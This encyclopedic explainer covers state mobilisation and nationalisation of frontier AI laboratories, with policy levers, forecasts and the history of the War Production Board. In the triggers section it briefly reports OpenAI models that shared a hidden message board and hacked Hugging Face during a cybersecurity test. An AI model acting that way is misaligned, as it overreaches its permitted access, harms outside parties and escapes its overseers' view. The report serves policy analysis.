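# State mobilisation of AI development: war-production bodies, nationalisation and their precedents

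## What state mobilisation of AI means

State mobilisation of artificial intelligence means that a government redirects private AI companies, their staff and their hardware to a national purpose. Governments have mobilised industries before, mostly in wartime. In 1942 the United States set up the War Production Board, which told manufacturers what to make and decided who got steel, copper and aluminium. Since 2024 researchers and a congressional advisory commission have argued over whether the US government will, or should, do something similar with AI.

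State mobilisation would apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A government cannot easily separate civilian models from military ones, because a general-purpose model that drafts contracts can also search software for flaws that an attacker could use. A handful of companies, known in the field as laboratories, build these models and sell to the public. The leading American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their funding is overwhelmingly private. Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The AI Balance of Power*, puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year and private American investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024. The state paid for the decisive work in nuclear physics and space flight and controlled it from the start, whereas it would have to take control of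 AI that private companies have already built.

Compute is the computing power used to train and run a model. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or, more crudely, in numbers of chips. Unlike algorithms, which a spy can copy, chips come from a few factories, sit in very large buildings and draw on a local electricity grid. Officials can count them, which makes compute the part of AI most like wartime steel. By Segal's figures, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's capacity in AI chip clusters in May 2025, and China about 15 per cent.

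"Short timelines" means the expectation that AI able to do most human intellectual work will arrive within a few years. People in the field often call such a system artificial general intelligence (AGI), and use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in every field. Segal writes that many laboratory leaders think superintelligence could come in three to five years if models keep improving with size, data and computing power as they have so far; other researchers are more sceptical. The views of the president and a few advisers matter most for mobilisation. A government can legislate and wait if it expects these systems to take decades, but if it expects them in three years it has a reason to start a crash programme, a research and production effort that accepts high cost and waste in exchange for speed.

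### Production, decisions and ownership

A government can direct production, control a company's decisions or own the company, and it can do any one of these without the others. People who talk about "nationalising AI" tend to mix up the three.

A production body is an agency that directs production, meaning it decides what factories make and who receives scarce goods. It can put a priority rating on an order, which obliges the supplier to fill it before unrated or lower-rated orders, or it can make an allocation, which divides a scarce supply into fixed shares. American presidents get both powers from the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, which also lets them finance production for national defence. A government could use these powers to send next year's chips to one AI laboratory rather than another, or to move a data centre to the front of the queue for electrical transformers, while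 leaving laboratories free to train and sell whatever they liked.

Control over a company's decisions covers whether it releases a model, to whom and with what safeguards, and whether it accepts military work. When the state gains this control over privately owned firms through contracts, rules, access rights and pressure, this is usually called soft nationalisation.

Full nationalisation transfers a company or its assets to the state, but a private firm may still make the daily decisions. Under the government-owned, contractor-operated arrangement common in American munitions production during the Second World War, the state owned the plant and a private firm ran it. A small shareholding gives the state even less control, since the other shareholders can outvote it. A national project, meaning a single government-led programme that concentrates a country's frontier AI development, could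 use any mixture of these powers, and its members might remain private contractors.

### The ladder of state control

There are many intermediate positions between a free market and a seized company. The Cairo Review's 2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a staged escalation from visibility to conditional permission, then operational integration, and finally outright nationalisation.

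Visibility means that the government knows what the laboratories are building. In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the DPA to require developers of powerful models to report safety-test results and large computing clusters. The requirement proved easy to undo. The Trump administration revoked the order on its first day in office, according to the law firm Lewis Brisbois.

Under conditional permission, the state has a say in which models are released and who may use them. In 2026, for example, the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, saying it had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic answered that the problem was limited and did not justify a broad restriction. The Cairo Review says that cloud providers, intelligence agencies, the White House and the laboratory improvised the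 decision together because nobody had settled who had the authority to make it.

Operational integration begins when agencies build a model into their own work. Press reports in June 2026 said the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Anthropic has also placed engineers inside the agency. An agency that depends on a model will want guaranteed access to it and the right to override the supplier's objections. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons was roughly about these demands.

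The US government has a stake in AI hardware, through the chipmaker Intel, but so far none in the AI laboratories. There are only reports and remarks about stakes in the laboratories, such as Deutscher's (2026) *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*.

The rungs of the ladder are better read as degrees of state intrusion than as a sequence, because events have not followed a fixed order. The US government dropped mandatory reporting in January 2025, then later bought a stake in Intel and restricted a model's release.

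A government might stop short of full ownership mainly because it wants to make only a few of an owner's decisions. It cares who can obtain a model that finds software flaws, whether a rival can steal the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and whether its own forces can use the system in a crisis. It has no evident wish to set subscription prices. It can also influence the companies without owning them, because they need its help with chips, power, permits, government contracts and access to foreign markets. A buyout would add questions of compensation, liability and constitutional law that no court could resolve quickly.

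Controlling a company at arm's length has drawbacks. The company keeps its own aims and lawyers, and it knows more than the officials who supervise it. Segal warns that governments may be unprepared for sudden advances because the laboratories understand the technology better than regulators do. The power to order a company to hold back a dangerous model is of little use if officials do not know the model exists.

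### From "The Project" to soft nationalisation

Much of the present debate goes back to a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, he wrote that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He meant this more as a forecast than a wish, and modelled it on the spring of 2020, when officials dismissed Covid for weeks and Congress then appropriated more than a tenth of national income almost at once. He expected the government to respond to AI in the same way, first with neglect, then alarm, then sudden and clumsy action.

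Aschenbrenner's first reason was that no firm could protect its models against the full effort of Chinese intelligence without help from American intelligence. He also thought it absurd to leave a decisive military technology under the sole command of a chief executive, and he doubted that competing companies would slow down for safety if a pause might lose them the lead. These reasons support a strong government role, but they don't show that it must take the form of a single merged effort. Aschenbrenner himself allowed that the Project need not be literal nationalisation, and that the laboratories might have the kind of relationship with the Pentagon that Boeing or Lockheed Martin has.

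The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, soon endorsed the idea in its annual report, published on 19 November 2024. Its chairman said the commissioners had approved the report unanimously (Cleveland, 2024, *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland*). The first of the 32 recommendations in the Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The recommendation defines AGI inconsistently. It describes systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, but then adds that they would surpass the sharpest minds at every task, a much higher standard, so it would be hard to tell when the programme had succeeded.

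The Commission's proposals were also milder than the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggested. It asked for multiyear contracting authority, with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the secretary of defence to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the higher of the two priority ratings in the American system. Both measures would direct production without transferring a company to the state or giving an official a vote on what a laboratory releases. A plan of contracts and priority ratings suits the mood Axios (2025) described in Washington, where both parties were eager to outcompete China and there was little appetite for regulating AI.

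Three months before the Commission reported, Cheng and Katzke (2024) responded to Aschenbrenner in *Soft Nationalization*, calling the picture of a new Manhattan Project reductive. They expected the government to increase its control in steps, choosing among many policy levers as its security worries grew, with full nationalisation as a last resort. The paper lists thirteen sets of levers, each ranging from light to heavy. It includes measures that would need new legislation, whereas *AI Policy Levers*, an earlier survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI, covered the tools that existing American law offers for influencing AI.

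| Lever | A light form | A heavy form |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Monitoring of key data and incidents | Permanent government liaisons inside the laboratory |
| Management | Government advisers to the leadership | State appointment of executives |
| Joint projects | One-off contracts | Merger of laboratory teams into a federal agency |
| Development | Reports on large training runs | A ban on runs above a set size |
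| Customers | Disclosure of major customers | A state agency as sole distributor |
| Uses | Reports on use and misuse | State decision on every use |
| Compute | A register of chips and cloud use | State ownership of major clusters |
| Personnel | Security clearances | Conscription of key researchers |
| Research | Classification of some findings | State ownership of intellectual property |
| Cybersecurity | Reports of security incidents | Compulsory audits by government agencies |
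| Containment | Isolated environments for testing | An off switch in a federal agency's hands |
| Shareholding | A minority stake | Purchase of the whole company |
| Profits and tax | Limits on moving profits abroad | A cap on investors' returns |

Many of the options have American precedents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants, and in the First World War the War Industries Board brought officials and businessmen together to manage production. Cheng and Katzke expected governments to use several options at once. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, intelligence about Chinese drone swarms leads Washington to require security clearances for key researchers, place its own representatives on company boards and issue permits for advanced chips, without buying any laboratories.

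The breadth of the list also weakens the term. It includes one-off contracts, among the lightest forms of state involvement, but thousands of firms sell to the government and nobody calls that nationalisation, even of a soft kind. The label fits better when the state can overrule a company on something important to the company.

Cheng and Katzke gave three main reasons for thinking outright consolidation unlikely. First, policymakers believe that private competition produced the American lead, and would fear losing it if consolidation removed rivals and incentives. Second, consolidation would be very difficult in practice, because Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than a trillion dollars and had integrated their AI work with the rest of their business, while Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, was worth about three trillion. Third, the government could probably get what it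 needed from lighter measures.

These reasons are not equally strong. Size is more of an obstacle with Google than with OpenAI or Anthropic, which a government could in principle take over without touching a conglomerate, though their cloud contracts would complicate the job. The faith in competition is a belief about ordinary technology, and leaders who became convinced that superintelligence was a year off could quickly abandon it. They would probably find a way round the legal difficulties too. The third reason is the strongest, because it holds even for a frightened government, provided that the lighter measures work. The disagreement with Aschenbrenner is therefore narrower than it sounds. Both sides expect private firms to come under heavy state influence, but they differ on whether fear will grow gradually enough for Washington to try the lighter measures first, and on whether the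 laboratories will end up merged.

### The position in December 2026

At the end of 2026 the leading American laboratories remain in private hands, and the state's hold on them rests largely on legally voluntary arrangements. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, lets the director of the NSA decide which models count as "covered" based on their cyber capabilities. It invites developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the models, and it disclaims any mandatory licence. Officials completed the detailed framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month the NSA's deputy director spoke of wanting access to every model (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI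 models, top official says*). The text was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system. Open calls for public ownership have reached political journalism, where *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction. President Trump was less definite when TIME raised the idea of government stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, replying, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

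## What would lead a government to mobilise

A president who "might" take a stake in an AI company is still far from mobilising the industry. Usually experts must first give a warning that a few officials believe. Then a shock or demonstration persuades those officials' superiors, the head of government decides to act, and money and legal authority follow. The process can stall at any step, sometimes for years, as it did with the atomic bomb.

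### Two American precedents

On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and hinting at German interest. Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House, delivered it on 11 October. Roosevelt responded by setting up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which met ten days later and approved about $6,000 for materials. The American effort stayed small for the next two years.

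British research gave Roosevelt's advisers their first good reason to think that anyone could build an atomic bomb soon enough to affect the war. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235, a rare isotope, rather than tonnes of ordinary uranium. A government committee code-named MAUD followed up their memorandum and reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible and that the material for the first one could be ready by the end of 1943. Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, presented the case to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941, and the president told him to speed up the research and work out what production would cost. Roosevelt approved full-scale plants, with the Army in charge of construction, on 17 June 1942.

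Einstein's letter took 26 months to produce a serious effort and more than 34 to produce a commitment to build, while the MAUD report led to a presidential decision in about three. Roosevelt gave Bush his instructions two months before Pearl Harbor, so the attack does not explain the difference. American entry into the war must have made the later approvals easier, though.

Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, offer an explanation that also applies to AI. Government money can speed up a project only once researchers have split the problem into well-defined parts that many teams can work on at once. Had Washington spent 40 per cent of GDP on nuclear weapons in 1932, it would probably still have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody knew which problems to spend the money on. Once such a roadmap exists, a state suddenly has a reason to spend heavily. The Manhattan Project and the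 Apollo moon programme each took about 0.4 per cent of American GDP at their peak, which Levin and Maas put at roughly $80 billion a year for an economy of 2020's size.

The government moved much faster after Sputnik. The Soviet Union launched the satellite on 4 October 1957, and the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) four months later, on 7 February 1958. President Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA, the civilian space agency, on 29 July, and it opened on 1 October, just under a year after the launch. Anyone with a suitable radio could hear the satellite, so Congress didn't need a committee to convince it that Sputnik was real. The bomb had needed an industry that did not yet exist, but this time the government already had rocket teams and an aeronautics agency to reorganise, and neither new agency took over a company.

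*Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, an essay in the Hamiltonian Journal by a recent political science graduate, argues that every major American public-private partnership came out of a crisis in which a rival exposed a weakness: the Axis advance in 1940, Sputnik in 1957, and Japan's lead in semiconductors in the 1980s. The semiconductor case shows that a trigger need not be sudden. Japanese firms had gained market share for years before a Defense Science Board report in 1987 made the loss a military concern. But the essay considers only crises that ended in mobilisation, so it doesn't show how often similar crises pass without it.

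### The argument from short timelines

The argument that short timelines lead to mobilisation has four premises: leaders believe the forecast, think the technology will be decisive for national security, do not trust private companies to control it, and think the state can act in time. All four must hold, so the argument is weaker than it sounds. If each had a 70 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all four holding would be 24 per cent.

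Officials in Washington have been slower than AI developers to believe that AGI could arrive soon. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk given in May 2025, the former Pentagon official Beall (2025) said the country had perhaps 1,000 days, or until early 2028. He thought many people in Washington were unaware that AGI could arrive soon, or discounted the possibility. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since given a shorter estimate. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote in 2026 that another year or two of the same progress would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Officials have reason to discount such forecasts when they come from people who sell AI. Their voters also expect slower progress. In a 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the public's median date for AI that reliably completes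 eight-hour software tasks was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction).

The Trump administration uses the language of mobilisation. In November 2025 it launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme for AI in science, with an order calling the task "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The June 2026 order on frontier models is more revealing about what leads a government to act. It is based on what models can already do in cyber operations, so an official could support it without holding any view about AGI.

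Leaders will probably find the premise about security the easiest to accept. Amodei compares the advantage of a country with powerful AI over one three years behind to that of Second World War marines over medieval swordsmen. Even a leader who doubts this may act on it. Levin and Maas argue that a government that thinks it could sprint to AGI will assume its rival can too, and may start early to avoid coming second. This reasoning need not end in a race, though. Beall held that the United States could only survive an AGI race with China, not win it, and wanted a treaty with Beijing as well as contingency plans for nationalisation. A frightened government might take control of the laboratories to slow them down.

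Distrust of AI companies is widespread, but it does not lead directly to state control. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reported a survey in which 69% of respondents supported forcing AI companies to hand half their stock to a public wealth fund. She presented the result alongside surging technology layoffs, so it may reflect economic anxiety more than a desire for a crash programme. Amodei worries that neither governments nor companies can safely be entrusted fully with AI. He proposes mandatory outside testing, with a government power to block models that fail on cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research. Free-market critics oppose government control. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes calls for central control, or even public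 ownership, as a recurring feature of technological revolutions.

The premise about time is the weakest of the four, and very short timelines weaken it further. According to Amodei, AI could go from an amusing toy to the full "country of geniuses" in the several years Congress can take to act. Leaders who expect transformative AI within a year have no time to build plants or staff a new agency, and can only give orders to existing companies. The Manhattan Project had three years after Roosevelt approved it. The government is also short of expertise. The think tank IFP has asked Congress for at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, which is about a thousandth of the annual cost of the sprint that Levin and Maas imagined.

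Money is less of an obstacle than it looked in 2020. Levin and Maas assumed that a sprint would cost more than private firms could pay, and they took the lack of multibillion-dollar laboratory budgets as a sign that AGI was not yet close enough for a sprint to reach. Private American investment in AI has since passed their figure of $80 billion a year. By their test, the sprint may already have begun without the state. A government that joined now would mostly contribute legal authority, access to electricity and protection against spies.

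Governments can also mobilise on a mistaken belief. Between 1983 and 1993 DARPA spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative, trying to build a machine intelligence that was not possible with the science of the time.

### The American triggers by late 2026

The Cairo Review lists four developments that could push Washington towards deeper control: a model that crosses a widely recognised threshold of dangerous capability, a loss of visibility into what the laboratories are doing, military dependence on frontier models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. By late 2026 the first three had partly occurred.

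Mythos crossed the capability threshold, at least for cyber operations. Anthropic released the model only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. The Cairo Review argues that the company had conceded the central premise of state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. The government responded with the voluntary testing order of June and the temporary restriction on Fable 5, both well short of a takeover.

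The clearest loss of visibility happened inside OpenAI. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the company trained models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board. OpenAI found out only after its models had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The episode only partly matches the Cairo Review's concern, which was training runs or deployments that regulators discover too late. Still, officials who rely on developers' reports could hardly have noticed before the developer did. Anthropic paused some work and tightened its security that summer, but Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions to slow down.

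The military increasingly depends on AI companies, as the NSA's use of Mythos shows. But agencies can also buy from OpenAI and other suppliers, so they do not yet depend on any one company enough to make its refusal intolerable.

No Chinese surprise on the scale of Sputnik has occurred. In June 2026, forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus expected the American lead in AI to be about two months at the start of 2027. With a lead this small, China could easily surprise the United States, but the gap has narrowed too gradually to cause a surprise so far. Even without one, a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, and the Cairo Review treats the phrase as an early sign of contingency planning.

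### Warnings from the laboratories and the nuclear analogy

In 2026 many of the loudest warnings came from the people building the systems, whereas the scientists who warned Roosevelt in 1939 had no product on the market. During the year these developers increasingly asked for public authority over the danger they described. In January Amodei warned of an imminent "real danger" from superhuman AI in an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed. In June Anthropic said the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause frontier development, in an article on recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems without human help). The blogger Manton Reece (2026), in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, found this convenient for a company whose revenue would continue during a pause. In July employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories wrote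 in a letter, quoted by Reece, that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time".

Amodei went further in September, when he called for slower development and a three-part regulatory plan. Karpf reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf welcomed the criticism of racing but doubted that the industry should police itself, least of all under the guidance of the company then winning the race. By 30 November, months after the administration had targeted his company, Amodei was proposing rules that would give regulators more power over frontier models (Reason, *Anthropic's CEO wants the government to decide*, 2026). Terry reported the next day in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) that the proposals got little support outside Anthropic. None of the proposals amounts to nationalisation,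 but they would settle who has the authority to stop a release, which a government would also need if it wanted to mobilise the laboratories.

President Trump has talked more about ownership than timelines. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) connected his June remarks about stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI with a proposed "Public Wealth Fund". Such a fund would share out AI profits and has little to do with preparing for superintelligence.

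Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, objects to comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons. He says his chips also run video games, medical imaging and logistics, and that he recommends them to his family, which he would not do with an atomic bomb. The Cairo Review warns that the more laboratory leaders describe AI as close to a weapon, the stronger they make the case for exceptional state authority over it. It adds that Beijing may take their comparisons as a signal of American intent. If both governments come to see AI as a weapon, the analogy could help to bring about the state takeover feared by those who use it.

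Huang sells the chips that weapons-style controls would restrict, but he is right that the comparison leaves out most of what the technology does. Amodei's position is more qualified than his critics suggest. He prefers to compare current models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and he wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. He reserves the comparison with "weaponizable nuclear materials" for later systems that might threaten humanity as a whole. Yet in the same essay he writes that AI will reset geopolitics as nuclear weapons did, perhaps more so, and that is the comparison defence officials are likely to remember.

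The order of events suggests that officials respond more to demonstrations than to analogies. Prominent figures in the field had warned of catastrophe well before 2026, but the Trump administration began by scrapping Biden's reporting rules. It turned to early access and release restrictions only after seeing what Mythos could do to software. The bomb analogy may have more influence on how governments respond than on whether they do, since officials who think of AI as a bomb will tend to favour secrecy and a single project.

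### What forecasters expect

The most careful forecast comes from Anderson-Samways and Delaney's *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, which reports a three-hour online workshop held in 2025 with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. The participants made individual estimates, read each other's reasons, looked at historical data, argued, and then revised their numbers. Assuming that someone in the United States develops, by the end of 2035, the first AI system that speeds up research on AI algorithms tenfold, they gave an average 34 per cent chance that a government-led project would build and acquire it. The policy experts averaged 40 per cent and the forecasters 28. A project counted only if the government decided when training started and stopped and also acquired the finished model, so even heavy regulation would not qualify.

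Participants gave only 4 of the 34 points to nationalising a company partway through the work. They gave 14 to a government-led consortium of laboratories, 9 to a single private contractor, 4 to a government laboratory and 3 to legally compelling a private firm. They expected Washington to prefer less coercive arrangements that let it draw on private talent.

The participants' estimate was well below the historical share of government-led innovations. Anderson-Samways and Delaney had collected 35 past American innovations in five categories, and the government-led share ranged from 23 per cent for earlier AI systems to 78 per cent for megaprojects. A statistical tool that weighted the categories equally produced 59 per cent. The participants' estimate was lower partly because of fears that AI would advance too fast, and cross the threshold too quietly, for the government to launch a project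 in time. They were very unsure, with 90 per cent intervals that averaged 11 to 61 per cent, and few changed their minds after discussion. They assumed only that the system would arrive by 2035, so their figure does not estimate how likely a government-led project would be under a president who expects the system within two years.

Forecasts on public sites cover a looser question and a shorter period. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) opened in June 2025 and covers any American AI company or project before 2029. The estimate was 23 per cent in June 2026, when 58 people had made forecasts, and 20 per cent once 82 had. According to Octagon AI, traders on the betting exchange Kalshi put the chance of operational control before 2030 at 40 per cent in April 2026. The Kalshi figure deserves little weight because only 419 contracts had been traded, and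 the price fell nine points and recovered within two days for no identified reason.

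## How the War Production Board directed American industry

The War Production Board (WPB) is the fullest American example of a body built to turn a president's decision to mobilise an industry into orders to particular firms. It ran from January 1942 until a few months after the war. The board owned almost no factories and left weapons buying to the armed services, so its power came from controlling materials and civilian output. President Roosevelt gave it this control only after several weaker bodies had failed.

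### The agencies before the board

The United States had tried central direction once before. It entered the First World War in April 1917 and created the War Industries Board that July, but the board had little authority until the financier Bernard Baruch took charge in March 1918. Baruch built his system on priority. When steel was short, the government had to decide how much should go to ships, guns and civilians, then make suppliers deliver in order of priority. The war ended eight months after he took charge. The historian Gropman notes in *Industrial Mobilization* that American forces had fought largely with French and British munitions.

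In 1920 Congress told the War Department to prepare better for the next war. The department's planners produced four industrial plans in two decades, the last only 18 pages long. The planners assumed that mobilisation would begin on the day war was declared, and gave military officers a large share of control over the economy. Roosevelt appointed a War Resources Board to review the plan in August 1939 and dissolved it in November. The board had no members from organised labour or farming, and Roosevelt doubted that Congress would pass the controls the plan required.

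Rearmament began in earnest in May 1940, when Germany attacked France. Roosevelt called for enough factories to build 50,000 aircraft a year. He also revived an Advisory Commission under a 1916 law, so he did not need a vote in Congress. Its seven members had no chairman and no power to give orders, and nobody told them which types of aircraft to plan for, but they helped secure a tax rule that let firms write off the cost of new munitions plants over five years.

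The Office of Production Management followed in January 1941, under William Knudsen of General Motors and the union leader Sidney Hillman. It could rank orders by priority, but it had no firm control over civilian manufacturing, and most firms preferred selling to consumers to making munitions. In July Leon Henderson, who ran a separate agency for prices and civilian supply, ordered carmakers to cut future production. Knudsen's office disputed his authority, and Roosevelt had to settle the quarrel. In August Roosevelt added a Supply Priorities and Allocations Board to divide materials among military, civilian and foreign users. Donald Nelson, a former Sears executive, ran the board, so he outranked Knudsen there while still reporting to him at the Office of Production Management. Departments that disliked a ruling could still appeal to the president.

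On 16 January 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt merged the two bodies into the WPB and gave all its powers to Nelson as chairman. The other members could only advise him. The table compares the date of each step with November 1943, when American war production peaked.

| Step | Date | What it repaired | What it left unrepaired | Months to peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Commission | May 1940 | Gave industry a voice in rearmament | No leader and no authority | 42 |
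| Office of Production Management | January 1941 | Put ratings and production under one office | Weak control of civilian output | 34 |
| Supply Priorities and Allocations Board | August 1941 | Weighed military and civilian needs together | Rulings open to endless appeal | 27 |
| War Production Board | January 1942 | Gave one person all the production powers | Military orders beyond its control in practice | 22 |
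| Controlled Materials Plan announced | November 1942 | Kept claims on metal within the supply | Shortages of valves, motors and other parts | 12 |
| Office of War Mobilization | May 1943 | Gave disputes a final judge below the president | Limited civilian part in military planning | 6 |

Each body inherited factories and contracts from the one before, so these intervals do not show how long each needed to take effect. Financial History (2012) reports that by the time Knudsen lost his post in January 1942, American factories had built over 19,000 aircraft and 3,900 tanks, and shipyards had built merchant vessels totalling 1.1 million tons. About 15 per cent of industrial production was going to the war effort when Japan attacked.

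### Halting civilian production

Nelson could compel any producer to accept a war order and could requisition property, but he far more often used the simpler power of prohibition. During the war the board issued about 400 orders banning the use of scarce materials in particular products, such as chrome in baby carriages, and about 350 that limited or stopped the manufacture of whole classes of goods. Most of these orders date from 1942. *Defensive War*, the account of that year in the Bureau of the Budget's *The United States at War* (1946), gives these figures. The Bureau advised Roosevelt on how to organise the war agencies and usually sided with civilian officials against the Army, so its judgements on disputes between them should be discounted somewhat.

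The car industry was the largest that the WPB converted to war production. It employed more than 500,000 people directly and used 80 per cent of the country's rubber and about half of its malleable iron. Nelson's earlier board had begun to cut car output in late 1941, and one of his first acts at the WPB was to end it. The last civilian car left the line on 10 February 1942, 21 months before war production peaked. Carmakers went on to build more than half of all American aircraft engines and about a fifth of all munitions.

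Other industries converted more slowly, partly because of who ran the board's branches. Nelson relied on executives who stayed on their companies' payrolls and received a token dollar a year from the government. He barred them from decisions about their own firms and would not let anyone head the branch for the industry he came from. These rules limited favouritism, but they also meant some branch chiefs knew little about the industries they directed. In March 1942 an official named Guthrie resigned over delays in converting the makers of refrigerators, radios, carpets and other goods. The publicity embarrassed the board, which then issued a rush of stop orders. By 21 April Nelson could promise to complete conversion by the end of May.

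### Why priority ratings inflated

Stop orders freed factories and metal, but the board still had to direct the metal to the right places. At first it used the priority ratings it had inherited, which put some orders ahead of others. A contractor could apply its rating to its own orders from suppliers for anything it judged it needed.

Suppose a mill can ship 100 tonnes of steel plate in a month. Three war contractors place top-rated orders totalling 140 tonnes, and a locomotive works places a lower-rated order for 20. The mill fills the top-rated orders as they arrive until the steel runs out. An official who allocates the same 100 tonnes can divide it differently.

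| Buyer | Rating | Tonnes ordered | Delivered under ratings | Delivered under one possible allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipyard (first to order) | Top | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Tank maker (second) | Top | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Engine plant (third) | Top | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Locomotive works | Lower | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | | 160 | 100 | 100 |

The engine plant now has a top rating but no steel. Its military customer will ask for a still higher rating, and if it succeeds, the other two customers will want the same. Once all three orders have the higher rating, they still total 140 tonnes. Buyers also learn to order early and to ask for more than they need. If each contractor inflates its order by a quarter, top-rated demand rises to 175 tonnes with no increase in production.

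Priority ratings followed much the same course in Washington. Officials began in 1940 with grades A, B and C, each with ten subdivisions. When A-rated orders started to crowd each other out, officials added A-1-a and similar grades, and later AA and AAA. In mid-1942 Time magazine reported that demand for essential uses of steel was 117 per cent of American mills' maximum output. The armed services, the Maritime Commission (which built merchant ships) and the Lend-Lease programme of aid to allies accounted for 67 percentage points. Essential industries such as railways accounted for 14, new plants for materials such as aluminium and rubber for 18, and other highly rated users for the remaining 18.

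The board had made the problem worse in March 1942 by letting the Army-Navy Munitions Board issue all military ratings. The WPB's own Requirements Committee set shares of metal for each quarter, but the officers who issued ratings did not keep within them. The ratings also never expired. According to *Defensive War*, a rating became only a "hunting license". In June 1942 the WPB received as many as 130,000 applications for ratings in a single week.

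Congress fed the inflation by appropriating almost $100 billion in the first six months of the war and another $60 billion in the next four. The armed services placed over $100 billion of contracts in the first half of 1942, more than the economy had produced in its best previous year. The services competed for the same steel and valves, and nobody checked whether their orders were compatible. Some locomotive plants switched to tanks when the country needed locomotives more, and contractors built factories that never had enough labour or materials to run.

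### The feasibility dispute

Ratings and allocations both divide a fixed supply, and neither helps much if the total programme exceeds that supply. In January 1942 the WPB added up the services' still incomplete plans for the year and got about $60 billion. It estimated that the economy could deliver about $40 billion. American industry eventually beat that estimate by 10 per cent, which still left a gap of about $16 billion.

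The economist Robert Nathan headed the board's Planning Committee, and Simon Kuznets, who had pioneered national income statistics, ran its research section. They estimated how much the country's workers and factories could produce, then subtracted what civilians needed to keep working. The remainder was the most that could go to the war. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) describes this as using gross national product and the labour force to challenge military demands. The method did not require knowledge of secret strategy, which the officers would not share.

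Nathan's committee warned in March 1942 that the programme was too large. Nelson took the problem to Roosevelt but insisted that the services make their own cuts. The Army's supply plan for 1942 fell from $62 billion in February to $38 billion in late May, then rose to $40 billion in September. On 6 October Nathan told the full board that the $115 billion programmes for 1943 were impossible. General Brehon Somervell, who ran Army supply, led the opposition, with Admiral Robinson and the under-secretary of war, Robert Patterson. The Hoover Institution's *Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a review of Jim Lacey's book on the dispute, explains that the two sides were also arguing about whether the Allies could be ready to invade Europe in 1943.

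Somervell's side could say that high targets had worked, since Roosevelt's demand for 60,000 planes in 1942 had alarmed experts but probably made manufacturers more ambitious. The economists answered that a target above the physical limit reduces useful output, because factories get ahead on the easy parts and fall behind on the hard ones, leaving products unfinished for lack of a single item. Inspectors found that some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months, while escort ships urgently needed to fight submarines had none. During the summer and autumn, scores of production lines, perhaps hundreds, stopped briefly because they had run out of materials.

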